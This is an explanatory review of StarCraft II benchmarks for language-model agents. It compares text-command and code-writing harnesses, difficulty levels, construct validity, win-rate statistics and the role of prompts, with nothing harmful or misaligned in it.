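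The changes between levels also differ in kind from task to task. Li and colleagues suggest using the levels to test how well a method generalizes, for example by training on level 2 and testing on level 3. In task 7, that would test whether a model can handle more of the same enemies, because level 3 adds no new unit types. In task 5, level 3 introduces Swarm Hosts, so the model would face an enemy it had not met in training. In task 1, the enemy stays the same but the model's own units lose an upgrade, so two Adepts need about 16 seconds of shooting, rather than 11 seconds, to kill seven Drones.

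### Protection against easy tasks but not hard ones

The levels exist because learning agents had become too good at SMAC. Li and colleagues note that existing methods could win every game in most of its battles. When nearly all models score close to 100%, researchers can't tell them apart. A harder version of the task solves this problem, called a ceiling effect. Task 3 already needs a harder version because three models won every game at level 1. Researchers could test those models at level 2, but there are no published scores for them there.

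As with memory in task 3, a harder level doesn't necessarily require more of the skill the task is labeled as testing. The Spore Crawler in task 2 makes the fight more dangerous for Phoenixes, but lifting and shooting a Drone is no more complicated. If scores fall at level 2, it may be because the units die sooner.

The three levels don't reduce floor effects, because levels 2 and 3 only make a task harder. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored zero in 13 of the 21 combinations of task and level, including level 1 of tasks 4 and 6. The kill/death ratio still varies where the score is zero, but it is an unreliable substitute. In task 6, it rose from 0.20 at level 2 to 0.26 at level 3, although the enemy had four more Queens. This may be noise, or the model may have killed more of some valuable unit at level 3, and the published averages aren't enough to tell which.

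Easier versions would be more useful for these tasks. In task 4, the twelve Stalkers could first face six Roaches, then eight, then ten. A model's score would be the number of Roaches against which it wins half its games. Every model that can win at all would score above the floor, and stronger models would score higher. The steps would also be roughly comparable, since each adds the same kind of enemy. Experiments on human hearing use a similar method, in which the tester adjusts the volume until a person detects the sound about half the time.

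### Whether the tasks measure separate skills

If the skill labels are right, tasks with the same labels should rank models in a similar order, and tasks with different labels should rank them less similarly. Psychologists call the first pattern convergent validity and the second discriminant validity, and use both to check construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure.

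Tasks 1 and 3 share one label, task understanding, but their rank correlation is about −0.25. The calculation starts from each model's ranks by win rate, with tied models sharing the average rank:

| Model | Rank on task 1 | Rank on task 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.5 | 2 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 5.5 | 2 |
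| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two columns. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ as a model's two ranks and 4.5 as the average rank, it is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum (a_i - 4.5)(b_i - 4.5)}{\sqrt{\sum (a_i - 4.5)^2 \sum (b_i - 4.5)^2}} = \frac{-10}{\sqrt{41.5 \times 40}} \approx -0.25.$$

With eight models, an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.8 to +0.6, so the true correlation could be positive or negative. The estimated correlation also depends heavily on single models, changing to −0.04 without Claude 3 Haiku and to −0.56 without GPT-4o. Distinguishing a correlation of −0.25 from zero would take about 60 models even if the ranks were exact, which they aren't with 20 games each.

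The lack of a clear positive correlation is still a little surprising, because larger models usually do better on most tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analyzed scores from a large public leaderboard and found that when researchers apply the statistical methods psychologists use to find human abilities, the main "ability" is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Kearns therefore proposes a statistical model for identifying separate capabilities in the variation that remains after accounting for size. The StarCraft scores can't support that kind of analysis because there are too few of them and most of the companies don't publish their models' sizes.

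The other tasks give the labels little support. Tasks 1 and 5 share only unit abilities, yet their rank correlation is about 0.7, compared with 0.1 for tasks 5 and 7, which have identical labels. This difference could easily be due to chance with only seven models, but if it persisted with more, the labels would be a poor guide to which tasks belong together.

The evidence that task 4 measures the same thing as SMAC is somewhat better. Six of the models also played seven SMAC battles, which depend on unit control. In one battle, nearly all the kill/death ratios are zero. In each of the other six, the ratios are positively correlated with those from task 4, with rank correlations from about 0.2 to 0.9. But much of the agreement comes from one weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, which came last every time. Without it, the correlations range from −0.4 to 0.9.

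### Comparing the tasks with a checklist for benchmarks

Many language-model benchmarks offer weak evidence for what their scores mean. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% came with evidence that they measured what they were meant to. The review covers papers up to 2024, so it doesn't include the conference version of LLM-PySC2, but its eight recommendations still apply to these tasks.

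The first is to define the ability and measure its parts separately. Li and colleagues name skills such as "task understanding" and "planning" but don't define them in a way others could check. Each task has at least two skill labels and only one victory condition, so no win rate measures one skill alone.

Bean and colleagues also advise designers to control for other abilities that affect the score, such as producing the required output format, by testing them separately. For StarCraft, a short written test with no fighting could give the model an order in plain words, such as "lift the Drone at the top left with the healthiest Phoenix", to check whether it writes the right action with the right tags. A model that passed this test and still lost task 2 would have a problem with tactics rather than notation.

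A task can also isolate a skill by making every other route to victory fail, as *HLSMAC* tries to do. In one of its scenarios, an enemy army attacks the player's main building while the player's seven Zealots are elsewhere on the map. The scenario was adjusted until the Zealots could no longer get back in time to defend the building. The intended solution is to threaten the enemy's own base, which makes the attackers turn back. Task 1 has no such safeguard, so Adepts can win by walking straight in.

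Even this kind of design needs checking against what players do, and simple counts can help. In another *HLSMAC* scenario, human experts lowered a barrier once to let enemy Zerglings in and raised it once to trap them. Learning algorithms typically raised and lowered it hundreds of times. Some still won, but the count suggests they hadn't learned how the trap works.

Li and colleagues write that their scenarios are common in professional competitions, which is a good reason to care about them, but a label like "memory" rests on one hand-made scenario. Bean and colleagues recommend drawing test items from the whole range of possible ones. Randomizing starting positions and army sizes would be a step towards this, and would also help with contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a test during training. The LLM-PySC2 code has been public since 2024, and the paper describes the right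 tactics for several tasks. Knowing the tactic wouldn't be enough to win the game, but it would make a high score on task understanding harder to interpret.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmarks reusing older material compare their results with the original. Learning agents can win most SMAC battles nearly every time, so a language model's score of zero there shows a weakness in the model or its harness. There is no comparable evidence that task 4 or task 6, both among the eight new tasks, can be won.

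Li and colleagues did better on analyzing errors, which Bean and colleagues recommend as a way to check whether models fail for the reasons a benchmark is meant to test. They print full observations and replies for several failures and suggest causes. By contrast, GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems that Bean and colleagues use as an example, came without an error analysis. However, Li and colleagues don't report how often each mistake occurred, so readers can see that a model misplaced a Psi Storm but can't tell whether such mistakes lost the models two games or fifty.

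The checklist is also limited because expert reviewers often disagree about whether a benchmark meets a criterion. When two reviewers assessed the same benchmark, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Scores from newer models

There appear to be no published scores on any of the eight tasks for a model released after DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), which played the Adept raid in the follow-up study. *RTSGameBench* (2026) includes an agent based on LLM-PySC2, but the benchmark uses a different strategy game, so the researchers had to rebuild the agent. The rebuilt version orders groups of units to move, and fixed rules handle the fighting. It cannot directly control unit abilities, which is one of the main skills the original tasks are meant to test.

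Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost almost every game when they played other StarCraft II scenarios through the LLM-PySC2 harness. Those scenarios require more complex plans than a worker raid, so the results don't reliably predict how the same models would do on tasks 1 to 7. But the losses suggest that a newer model alone may not be enough to raise the scores.

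## The same battles fought by text commands and by written code

When a model loses through the LLM-PySC2 harness, the cause could be the model or the harness, and scores from a single harness can't show which. SMAC's small battles allow a comparison because two groups have tested language models on the same maps in different ways. Li and colleagues adapted seven of the maps for LLM-PySC2, where the model gives orders in text, one step at a time. In *LLM-SMAC*, Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a model write a Python script before the battle. The script then commands the units at every game step, and the model is not involved again until the battle ends.

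One model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2.5, fills three roles in this method. As planner, it reads a description of the units and the map and proposes tactics and the conditions for using each. As coder, it turns the plan into a script, which plays ten test games. As critic, it reads the results, including win rates, damage figures and error messages, and decides whether the next round should change the plan or only the code.

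The table gives the published win rates for the seven maps. It also includes a simple scripted player from Samvelyan and colleagues that has its whole army attack the closest enemy until that enemy dies, then the next closest.

| Map | Model's units | Enemy | Attack-the-closest rule | Best text-command model | Python script | Planning rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | 90% | 25% | 100% | 31 |
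| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 42% | 4% | 100% | 22 |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 81% | 50% | 100% | 11 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 3 Stalkers | 3 Zealots | no score | 0% | 100% | 3 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | 0% | 5% | 100% | 18 |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler | 0% | no score | 100% | 23 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 0% | 0% | 0% | no winning script |

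The text-command column shows the best result among six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo played 50 games per map and the others played 20, so the 5% is one win in 20 games. Together, the six models won 38 of 150 games on 1c3s5z, 25 on 2s3z, and at most two on each of the other four maps with scores.

### What the maps demand

In the first three battles both sides have the same army, and the main tactic is to concentrate fire. The attack-the-closest rule does little else, yet it beat every text-command model on all three maps. The models had the same advice in their prompt, so the problem was in carrying it out. On 2s3z, Li and colleagues saw the Stalkers sometimes leave the battlefield, after which the Zealots died sooner.

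Idle units may be another cause. Samvelyan and colleagues switched off automatic return fire for the player's units in SMAC so that a learning agent would have to discover the tactics itself. If LLM-PySC2 keeps these modified units, a Stalker whose target has just died stands still until its next order arrives. This delay barely affects a player who gives orders several times a second, but a player who gives them once a second could lose much of their firepower.

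In 2s_vs_1sc, which needs a different tactic, two Stalkers fight a Spine Crawler, a fixed Zerg defence that hits ground units hard. The Stalkers lose if they just stand and shoot. Their shields recharge once they stop taking damage, so they can take turns as the target while the other recovers. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may not have known that shields recharge.

On 2c_vs_64zg, the terrain matters most. A Colossus is a tall walking machine that can climb up and down cliffs, while Zerglings have to go around them. *SMAC-R1* (Deng, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and longer account of the script method, describes two Colossi that climb back and forth over a cliff and leave most of the Zerglings on the wrong side. Its planner had a description of the map's terrain. The text observations in LLM-PySC2 list units and coordinates, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that text alone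 limits what an agent can understand about terrain. A model that lost here may not have known that there was a cliff. GPT-4o, which had the highest kill/death ratio on this map (0.56), killed the equivalent of at most 22 of the 64 Zerglings per game.

Neither method won 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the enemy has one extra Zealot, but a language model in *SMAC-R1* did write a winning script for it. Deng and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on scripts that had won other battles, and then trained it further by reinforcement learning with the win rate as its reward. During that second stage, it wrote nearly 4,000 scripts for this map. Most were useless (the median reward was zero), but the best received the full reward of 1.0, which means it won all its test games. DeepSeek's zero therefore means only that its search ended without finding a winning script.

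### Retreating while firing

The clearest case is 3s_vs_3z, where the scripts won every game and the text-command models won none of 150. Zealots fight only at arm's length, but there they do about twice as much damage per second as a Stalker. By the game's usual figures, the two units have 150 and 160 health and do about 18.6 and 9.7 damage per second. Under the same attrition law as for task 4, if the Stalkers stand still and shoot, the share of the Zealots that survives is about

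$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{160}{150} \times \frac{9.7}{18.6}} \approx 0.67.$$

The Stalkers would all die and kill one Zealot. The best kill/death ratio among the text-command models was 0.15, which corresponds to at most 0.8 Zealots killed per game. This fits Li and colleagues' observation that the models left their Stalkers in place even while Zealots were hitting them.

The way to win is to retreat between shots, which players call kiting. A Stalker takes about 1.3 seconds to reload. In that time it can walk about 5.5 units, while a Zealot chasing it covers about 4.2. The Stalker can therefore keep firing without letting the Zealot catch up if it walks away during each reload, then turns to shoot.

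DeepSeek didn't get this right at once. *SMAC-R1* prints two versions of its code for Stalkers against Zealots. In the first, a Stalker with a Zealot nearby walked towards the centre of the map, wherever the Zealots happened to be. The critic judged that the plan was sound and the code too crude. In simplified form, the corrected version is:

```
for each Stalker:
    if the nearest Zealot is within firing range:
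        move 5 units away from it, turned by 45 degrees
    otherwise:
        attack the weakest Zealot
```

The old version ignored the enemy's position, while the new one recalculates the direction of retreat each time. This also addresses a problem Deng and colleagues noticed on small maps, where units backed into the edge and got stuck. On a related map with four Zealots, the winning script had one Stalker lead the enemy around while the other two shot at the weakest Zealot. The script also won against three Zealots and against five without any changes.

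Giving these orders by text is awkward but possible. In StarCraft II an attack order normally lasts until the target is dead, so a retreat queued behind an attack starts far too late. The model would have to order the retreat first and the attack second, and pick a retreat distance that takes about as long to cover as the weapon takes to reload. It would also have to repeat this at every step with new coordinates, whereas in a script the rule only has to be written once.

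### Everything else that differs

The interface is only one of the differences between the two set-ups, and the published results don't isolate it.

No model appears in both the text-command and the written-code results. DeepSeek-Coder-V2.5 has 236 billion parameters and was trained specifically to write code. But it belongs to about the same generation as GPT-4o, so a large difference in general ability is unlikely to explain a gap between 0% and 100%.

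The rate of commands differs more. The SMAC maps may use the one-second steps of the sample prompt for task 2. If so, a Zealot that starts at the edge of a Stalker's range reaches it after about two decisions, and the Stalker then loses more than a tenth of its health with every second of contact. The software that runs the scripts usually calls them several times a second. Li and colleagues advise against comparing their SMAC scores with those of reinforcement learning because the two give commands at different rates, and the same warning applies to comparisons with scripts. The game waits for the model, so researchers could query it four times a second if they paid for the extra queries.

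Practice is probably the most important difference. The text-command models started each game afresh, while DeepSeek received feedback on how its scripts had failed and tried again. On the six maps it eventually won, it needed between 3 and 31 rounds of planning. With ten test games per script, 31 rounds can mean more than 300 games on one small map. None of the six had a successful script in the first round, so if Deng and colleagues had stopped there, as the text-command test in effect does, the column of perfect scores would have looked much worse.

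The follow-up study by the LLM-PySC2 team helps to separate these explanations because its fight between three Stalkers and three Zealots also used text commands. GPT-3.5 Turbo won none of its 50 games of this match-up in the original harness. In the revised harness, it won 35% before any practice and 95% afterwards. The first increase is far too large to be luck, and it came with a change of harness while the model stayed the same. The revised harness's more frequent commands may be part of the reason. The second increase came from feedback. An old model giving text commands nearly matched the scripts, at least on this map.

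The scripts' perfect scores are also somewhat uncertain because each is based on only ten test games. Ten wins out of ten give a 95% interval from 72% to 100%, and if the search stopped at the first script to win all ten, it favored scripts that got lucky. A script with a true win rate of 80% wins ten games in a row about 11% of the time, and among twenty such scripts, the chance that at least one does so is about 90%. Most of DeepSeek's early scripts were probably much worse than that, but some of the 100% figures would likely fall a little in a longer test. They would still be well above the text-command scores. Even on 1c3s5z, where the gap is smallest, the difference between ten wins in ten and ten in twenty would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

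A low score from text commands doesn't show that language models lack the tactic a map requires. A model from 2024 could describe and program the right tactics for six of these maps once it had feedback, and GPT-3.5 Turbo went from never winning 3s_vs_3z to winning it often, though the model itself hadn't improved. Some models in Li and colleagues' table may still have lacked the tactics. Llama 3.1 8B, which killed almost nothing on 3s_vs_3z, may well be one of them. The results also don't show that code is the better interface when everything else is equal.

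A fair test would use one model and vary the interface and the feedback separately. The model would write scripts with and without test games to learn from, and give text commands with and without the same number of practice games. Calling the scripts only once a second would show how much their results depend on speed. If a script that won every game at full speed won only 20% at that rate, the original text-command score would largely reflect how often the harness lets the model act.

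### Winning with almost no view of the battle

Another reason to be careful with the high scores is that each SMAC map starts with the same units in the same places, so a player who has practised enough could win by repeating a fixed series of moves. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether this happens. They trained two kinds of policy, or learned rule for choosing actions, with two leading reinforcement-learning algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. One kind received the usual information about nearby friends and enemies. The other received the time-step number and the identity of the unit it was controlling, but not any unit's position or health. They repeated the training three times for each condition.

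On 2s3z, 3s5z and 1c3s5z, the nearly blind MAPPO policies did as well as the sighted ones. On 2c_vs_64zg, MAPPO learned nothing without sight, but QMIX still did well. Sight made a large difference on some other maps, although the blind policies often won there too. Both blind versions failed on only four of the fourteen maps on SMAC's main list, including 3s5z_vs_3s6z. 3s_vs_3z isn't on the main list.

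"Blind" is slightly too strong a word, because these policies also received the list of actions available at each moment, according to the paper's appendix. In SMAC a unit can attack only enemies in range, so the list shows which enemies are close enough to shoot. A policy could in principle react in a simple way, by waiting for an enemy to appear on the list and then shooting. Elsewhere in the paper, Ellis and colleagues remove the list from a harder version of the benchmark because agents could use it to infer their targets.

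QMIX learns to estimate how much reward its units will still collect from a given moment. In a second experiment, which didn't depend on winning, Ellis and colleagues hid all information about the units and trained a new network to reproduce those estimates from what was left, essentially the time step. The typical error was 5% to 10% of the average estimate for most of a battle and about 15% at its worst. Averaged over the battle, it was below 12% on every map they tested except one. The time step was mostly enough to reproduce the estimates because the battles kept unfolding in the same way.

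A win on a fixed map is therefore weak evidence that a player reacts to what the enemy does. The problem is worse for players that practise on the map. A text-command model in its first game has no earlier games to draw on, so GPT-4o mini can't have won half its games on 1c3s5z by memorising that battle through play. DeepSeek had up to 31 rounds on one map, and its prompt included its units' starting coordinates. A script could have those coordinates built in and fail if the units started elsewhere.

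The printed script chooses its direction based on the distance to the nearest Zealot. One script beat three, four and five Zealots, which is good evidence that it does more than replay a fixed sequence. Ellis and colleagues use the term "open-loop" for the blind policies. Deng and colleagues use it for their scripts, but they mean that the language model has to plan without observing the battle, which the finished script can observe as it runs.

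Observing the battle only once a second can't by itself explain a text-command model's loss on 2s3z, because the blind policies won there while observing almost nothing. However, those policies had trained on a huge number of identical battles and still gave orders at every step, and a language model in its first game has neither advantage.

### Starting from a different place each time

SMACv2, the benchmark that Ellis and colleagues built in response, generates a new battle for every game. It picks each side's units at random, with fixed probabilities, from three types per race. In some games, the player's units start at random points on one side of the map, with the enemy in mirror image on the other. In the rest, the player's units start in the middle, with enemies along all four diagonals. Units also have their true sight and attack ranges, which vary by type, whereas SMAC gave every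 unit the same ranges.

These changes had the intended effect. The blind policy didn't learn to play well on any of the new maps, even those where sighted policies often won. Hiding information about the units also made QMIX's estimates harder to reproduce. Compared with a network given all the information, the error grew by at least 12% of the average estimate on the new maps that Ellis and colleagues tested, and by at most 7% on the old ones.

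LLM-PySC2's own eight tasks are closer to the old SMAC in this respect. Li and colleagues list one fixed set of units for each task and difficulty level and do not mention random starting positions.

This matters fairly little for the published scores on those tasks, since the models had no practice and kept no memory between games. It matters more for methods that learn from play, like the one that took GPT-3.5 Turbo to 95% against three Zealots. Advice such as "retreat to the left" may work very well from one starting position but lose the battle from another. Practising on some starting positions and testing on others would show whether the model had learned to retreat from Zealots or only where to go on that map.

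## Full games against the built-in opponent

An agent wins a full game by destroying every enemy building. Income, production, scouting, timing and fighting all help it do this, so a win rate alone is weak evidence about any one of them. The built-in opponent does provide a ready-made difficulty scale, with ten fixed levels.

### The ten levels

| Level | Name | Unfair advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Very Easy, Easy, Medium, Hard, Harder, Very Hard, Elite | None |
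| 8 | Cheat Vision | Sees the whole map |
| 9 | Cheat Money | Also gathers resources faster |
| 10 | Cheat Insane | Gathers resources faster still |

Up to level 7, the opponent follows the same rules as the player, but it builds its economy faster and attacks with stronger armies as the level rises. Above that, it ignores some of the rules, and at level 8 it can see the player's army even when it normally couldn't. If level 8 otherwise plays like level 7, comparing a model's scores at the two levels would show how much its wins depend on the enemy not seeing its army. Most language-model studies stop at level 7 or below.

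The table uses Ma and colleagues' names for the levels, but other papers call level 6 "Harder" and level 7 "VeryHard". Level numbers are safer than names, because a win over the "Harder" opponent can mean level 5 or level 6.

### One model under three settings

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o mini play full games on a small map called Simple64, with 12 games at each of the first seven levels. They repeated this under three settings, which differ in how much of the game the harness handles.

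With "easy control", a single agent called the Commander gives the whole army orders such as attack, defend or retreat, and can send out scouts. When the Commander issues `<All_Units_Attack()>`, the harness chooses a point and sends a single attack order towards it, and the units then fight whatever they meet. With "standard control", separate agents move the units, pick their targets and use their abilities, as in the eight short tasks.

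With "easy build", the Developer agent writes `<Build_Gateway()>` and the harness finds a place for the building. With "standard build", the Developer has to ask another agent, the Builder, which controls a worker and gives exact screen coordinates.

| Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy control, easy build | 100% | 100% | 92% | 50% | 42% | 8% | 0% |
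| Standard control, easy build | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Easy control, standard build | 75% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At level 3, the model won 11 of 12 games when the harness handled both jobs and none when the agents had to do either one. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 100,000 tries.

This comparison is the paper's cleanest evidence on separate skills because the model, map, opponent level and victory condition stay the same while one job is reassigned. Tasks 1 and 5, by contrast, differ in their units, enemies and victory conditions, so a model's scores on them can differ for many reasons. The results show that GPT-4o mini could manage an economy and choose when to attack well enough to beat level 3, but that either unit control or building placement could prevent the win.

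It is unclear whether the agents' build or their control hurt results more. At level 2, the model won six games with standard control and two with standard build, a gap that chance would produce about 19% of the time. Li and colleagues did not test the agents doing both jobs together.

Each change also adds more than the skill it is named after. Standard control and standard build both add agents that have to coordinate by message, with the failures already seen in the Commander's exchanges. The harness has an intermediate building mode that would help separate these effects, in which the Builder only names a nearby building and the harness finds a free spot beside it. If the win rate recovered in this mode, coordinates would be the main problem. If it stayed low, the handover between agents would be a more likely cause. Li and colleagues report no scores for this mode.

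Judging by the printed logs, notation seems to have been a large part of the trouble with unit control. The printed extracts from a Zealot agent's log contain 19 attack orders for single units between steps 60 and 200, and all 19 have the same tag in both places, as in the earlier Sentry example. From step 100 on, the extracts contain only these orders and plain moves. The Zealots could still have hit enemies that came close while they stood idle, but the agent was not directing their attacks. The log covers only one game, so it can't show how often such errors decided the result.

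Li and colleagues report that the Builder often chose invalid or dangerous positions for buildings. In one printed reply, the Builder writes that a Pylon at [12, 14] is 89% complete and that it should wait before building anything else in that area. Pylons are small structures that raise the limit on army size and supply power to most other Protoss buildings. The Builder then orders a Cybernetics Core at [12, 15] and a Gateway at [12, 16]. Both buildings are three squares wide, so if one screen coordinate is about one square, they overlap each other and the Pylon. The side had 3,850 unspent minerals at the time.

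### TextStarCraft II

TextStarCraft II, an environment Ma and colleagues released in 2023 and presented at NeurIPS in 2024, leaves both jobs to scripts. The model reads its resources, unit counts, buildings, work in progress, research and the visible enemy forces. It then issues broad commands such as "train a Stalker", "build a Gateway" or "attack".

Its summarising method, Chain of Summarization, reduces the number of queries to the model. At each game step, simple rules condense the observation into a short text. After a fixed number of steps, the model receives these texts together, summarises them, analyses the situation and the enemy's likely strategy, and returns as many actions as there were steps. The harness queues the actions and carries out one per step. With ten steps per batch, the model would need a tenth as many queries, but it would choose the last action without seeing the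 results of the first nine.

Nine models won at least one game against level 5, playing Protoss against Zerg:

| Model | Games won, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned | 9 |
| Qwen 1.8B, fine-tuned | 8 |
| Gemini Pro | 5 |
| GLM-4 | 4 |
| Claude 2.1 | 3 |
| ChatGLM3 6B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 1 |

Ma and colleagues made the fine-tuned models by training small open models on records of GPT-3.5 Turbo's games. The models returned actions without writing out any reasoning, and mostly mass-produced Stalkers. One with 1.8 billion parameters won 40% of its games this way, which suggests that beating level 5 doesn't take much strategic reasoning, at least when scripts control the fighting.

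The quality of the routine matters more. In a separate comparison, Ma and colleagues tested each version of a model in 100 games. The version trained on all the records won 28, while the one trained only on the quarter of wins in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had made the fullest use of its population limit won 54.

The fine-tuned Qwen 1.8B also played ten games against each of four people. It lost every game to a professional and a grandmaster, won five against a player in the Gold league, and won all ten against a beginner. Because it faced only one person at each rank, "Gold level" is a rough description of its strength.

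### Beating the top standard level with a prompt

Ma and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with two prompts. With a basic prompt, it won 25% of its games at level 3 and none at level 5. With a prompt that led it through an overview, an analysis and a plan before each decision, it won every game at level 3 and half at level 5.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model*. They kept GPT-3.5 and the TextStarCraft II settings but replaced the prompt with one containing expert knowledge of the game. The agent won all 12 games at level 4, 9 of 12 at level 5, 9 of 12 at level 6 and 3 of 12 at level 7, the strongest opponent that doesn't cheat. They list the older prompt at 0 of 12 for level 6, while Ma and colleagues' own table gives 8%, or one win in 12. Either way, the improvement at level 6 is very unlikely to be luck. The agent's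 true win rate at level 7 is much less certain, because three wins in 12 give a 95% interval of 9% to 53%.

The prompt describes two tactics with a timetable for each. The agent should begin with Zealots and Stalkers, then switch to Carriers, the warships from task 7, and have at least six of them by the tenth minute. Many of the other instructions are close to a computer program. In simplified form:

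```
if workers > 16 and main buildings < 2:  build a main building
if workers > 25 and gas buildings < 1:   build a gas building
if workers < 80:                         train a worker
if army supply < 110 or total supply < 190:  do not attack
otherwise:                               attack
```

Supply is the game's measure of population, with a maximum of 200. The prompt also includes a worked example in which the player has 21 workers and one main building at 1:59. The right reply is to build a second main building, train one worker and leave the other three actions empty so that nothing else uses the minerals.

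Most of the improvement came from the prompt, since the model didn't change. It is harder to decide how much credit the model deserves for the wins themselves. It had to read each observation, find the rules that applied and keep following them for a whole game. Not every model could do this, and Llama 2 70B couldn't even produce usable commands in Ma and colleagues' tests. But people supplied the plan, the timings and the decision about when to attack. A win at level 7 is therefore good evidence that GPT-3.5 could follow a long set of conditional instructions, but weak evidence that it could devise a strategy.

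The model did make some choices, such as when to switch to Carriers. The prompt recommends them after about six minutes, or earlier against flying or heavy units. In the games that Li and colleagues analysed, the model switched between four and six minutes. It is unclear whether it was responding to the enemy or following the six-minute guideline loosely.

They also removed parts of the prompt and played three games with each shortened version against level 6. Without the tactics, the agent gathered gas but didn't build Carriers, and without the priority rules, it lacked the gas to build them. Neither version won a game. If the true win rate had stayed at 75%, three straight losses would happen less than 2% of the time, so both parts probably helped, though three games per version is a very small sample.

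As with EpicStar, the missing baseline is a script with the same rules and no language model. Comparing its win rate with the model's would show whether the model adds something, perhaps by handling situations the rules don't cover, or is only a more expensive way of running them. Another useful test would be to put a bad plan in the prompt, such as an army of Zealots against flying enemies, and see whether the model departs from it, as it should if it has some judgement of its own.

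At level 5, GPT-3.5 won 0%, 50% and 75% of its games under the three prompts. Five commercial models using Chain of Summarization won 15% to 60% of theirs. The samples are small, but the prompt seems to have mattered at least as much as the model. A result such as beating level 7 therefore reflects the prompt and harness as well as the model.

### Low-level actions, three races and play between agents

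*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SC2Arena, a benchmark in which the model commands units itself. Each action names particular units and a target or location in JSON, a structured text format. The benchmark also covers all three races, whereas LLM-PySC2 and TextStarCraft II were built around Protoss.

SC2Arena lists units by proximity to make their positions easier to follow in text. The list begins at the main building, and each later entry is the unlisted unit nearest to the one before it. Routine workers share a single entry, which shortens the list.

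Agents can also play each other and receive Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If agents A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of games for A is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

so a lead of 200 points corresponds to about 76%. Ratings avoid the ceiling of a fixed opponent, because a stronger agent can always join the pool. They also make it harder to succeed by exploiting one script's habits. But a rating only has meaning relative to the other agents in the pool.

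StarEvolve, the agent system that Shen and colleagues built for the benchmark, divides each decision between a Planner, which proposes a command in plain words, and an Executor, which turns it into JSON. One Verifier checks the Planner's command against a list of expert rules, and another checks the Executor's JSON for correct syntax, valid parameters and enough resources for the action. Rejected outputs go back for correction.

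The system then learns from games it has won. It keeps actions that were followed by growth, using the score

$$\text{score}(a_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} 0.95^k \sum_m \left(V_m(o_{t+k}) - V_m(o_t)\right),$$

where $V_m(o_t)$ is the value of a measure $m$, such as the army's size or the worth of all buildings, in the observation at step $t$. Twenty steps last about 30 seconds, and later gains count for less. The score credits an action with everything that happens in those 30 seconds, including the results of other actions, so a useless order during a period of fast growth could score well. An investment that takes several minutes to pay off may score badly.

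The level 6 results come from 60 games per model, 20 for each race against an opponent of the same race:

| Model in StarEvolve | Win rate | Valid actions | Tokens per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 48% | 2,340 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45% | 73% | 1,296 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73% | 89% | 1,437 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 72% | 86% | 1,398 |

At level 7 the fine-tuned model won 73% of its games. Training clearly taught it to write valid actions, but the evidence that it played better is weaker, because a gap between 55% and 72% would arise by chance about 9% of the time. It did win faster, averaging 410 seconds of game time instead of 812.

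The share of valid actions is a useful addition to the win rate because it separates some notation errors from bad decisions. The two measures don't always rise together in the table, where Qwen3 8B wrote far more valid actions than the untrained Qwen2.5 7B but won somewhat fewer games.

The 7B model won 55% of its games at level 6 even though it got more than half its actions wrong, while GPT-4o mini, with easy control and easy build, won only 8% at the same level. The Verifier's expert rules may explain part of the difference, as may the races and maps, so these results don't show that the 7B model is the better strategist.

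### Speed and the length of the observation

All these win rates depend on whether the game pauses while the model replies. The forum post *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* describes an attempt to repeat the TextStarCraft II results with the game running in real time. GPT-3.5 Turbo took about six seconds to reply on average, and its win rate against level 5 fell from 50% to zero. With longer artificial delays, it lost even to level 1.

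*Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework for Efficient Decision Making in Real-Time Strategy Scenarios* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents SEMA, a system that tries to solve this by shortening what the model reads. SEMA uses Qwen3-next-80b without further training. One agent makes decisions, a second retrieves similar moments from past play, and a third reviews each finished game and adds advice for the next.

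The shortening has two stages. A language model first cuts the list of 105 observed attributes, such as minerals or unit counts, to 33. During play, the system then links attributes that change together between decisions, estimates how much information each contributes to the network of links, and drops up to ten that contribute least. The strength of a link depends on the product of the two attributes' changes, so an attribute that hasn't changed has no links then. This second stage removes a lot of repetition, but it could also remove an important fact that stays constant, such as the absence of any defence against flying units.

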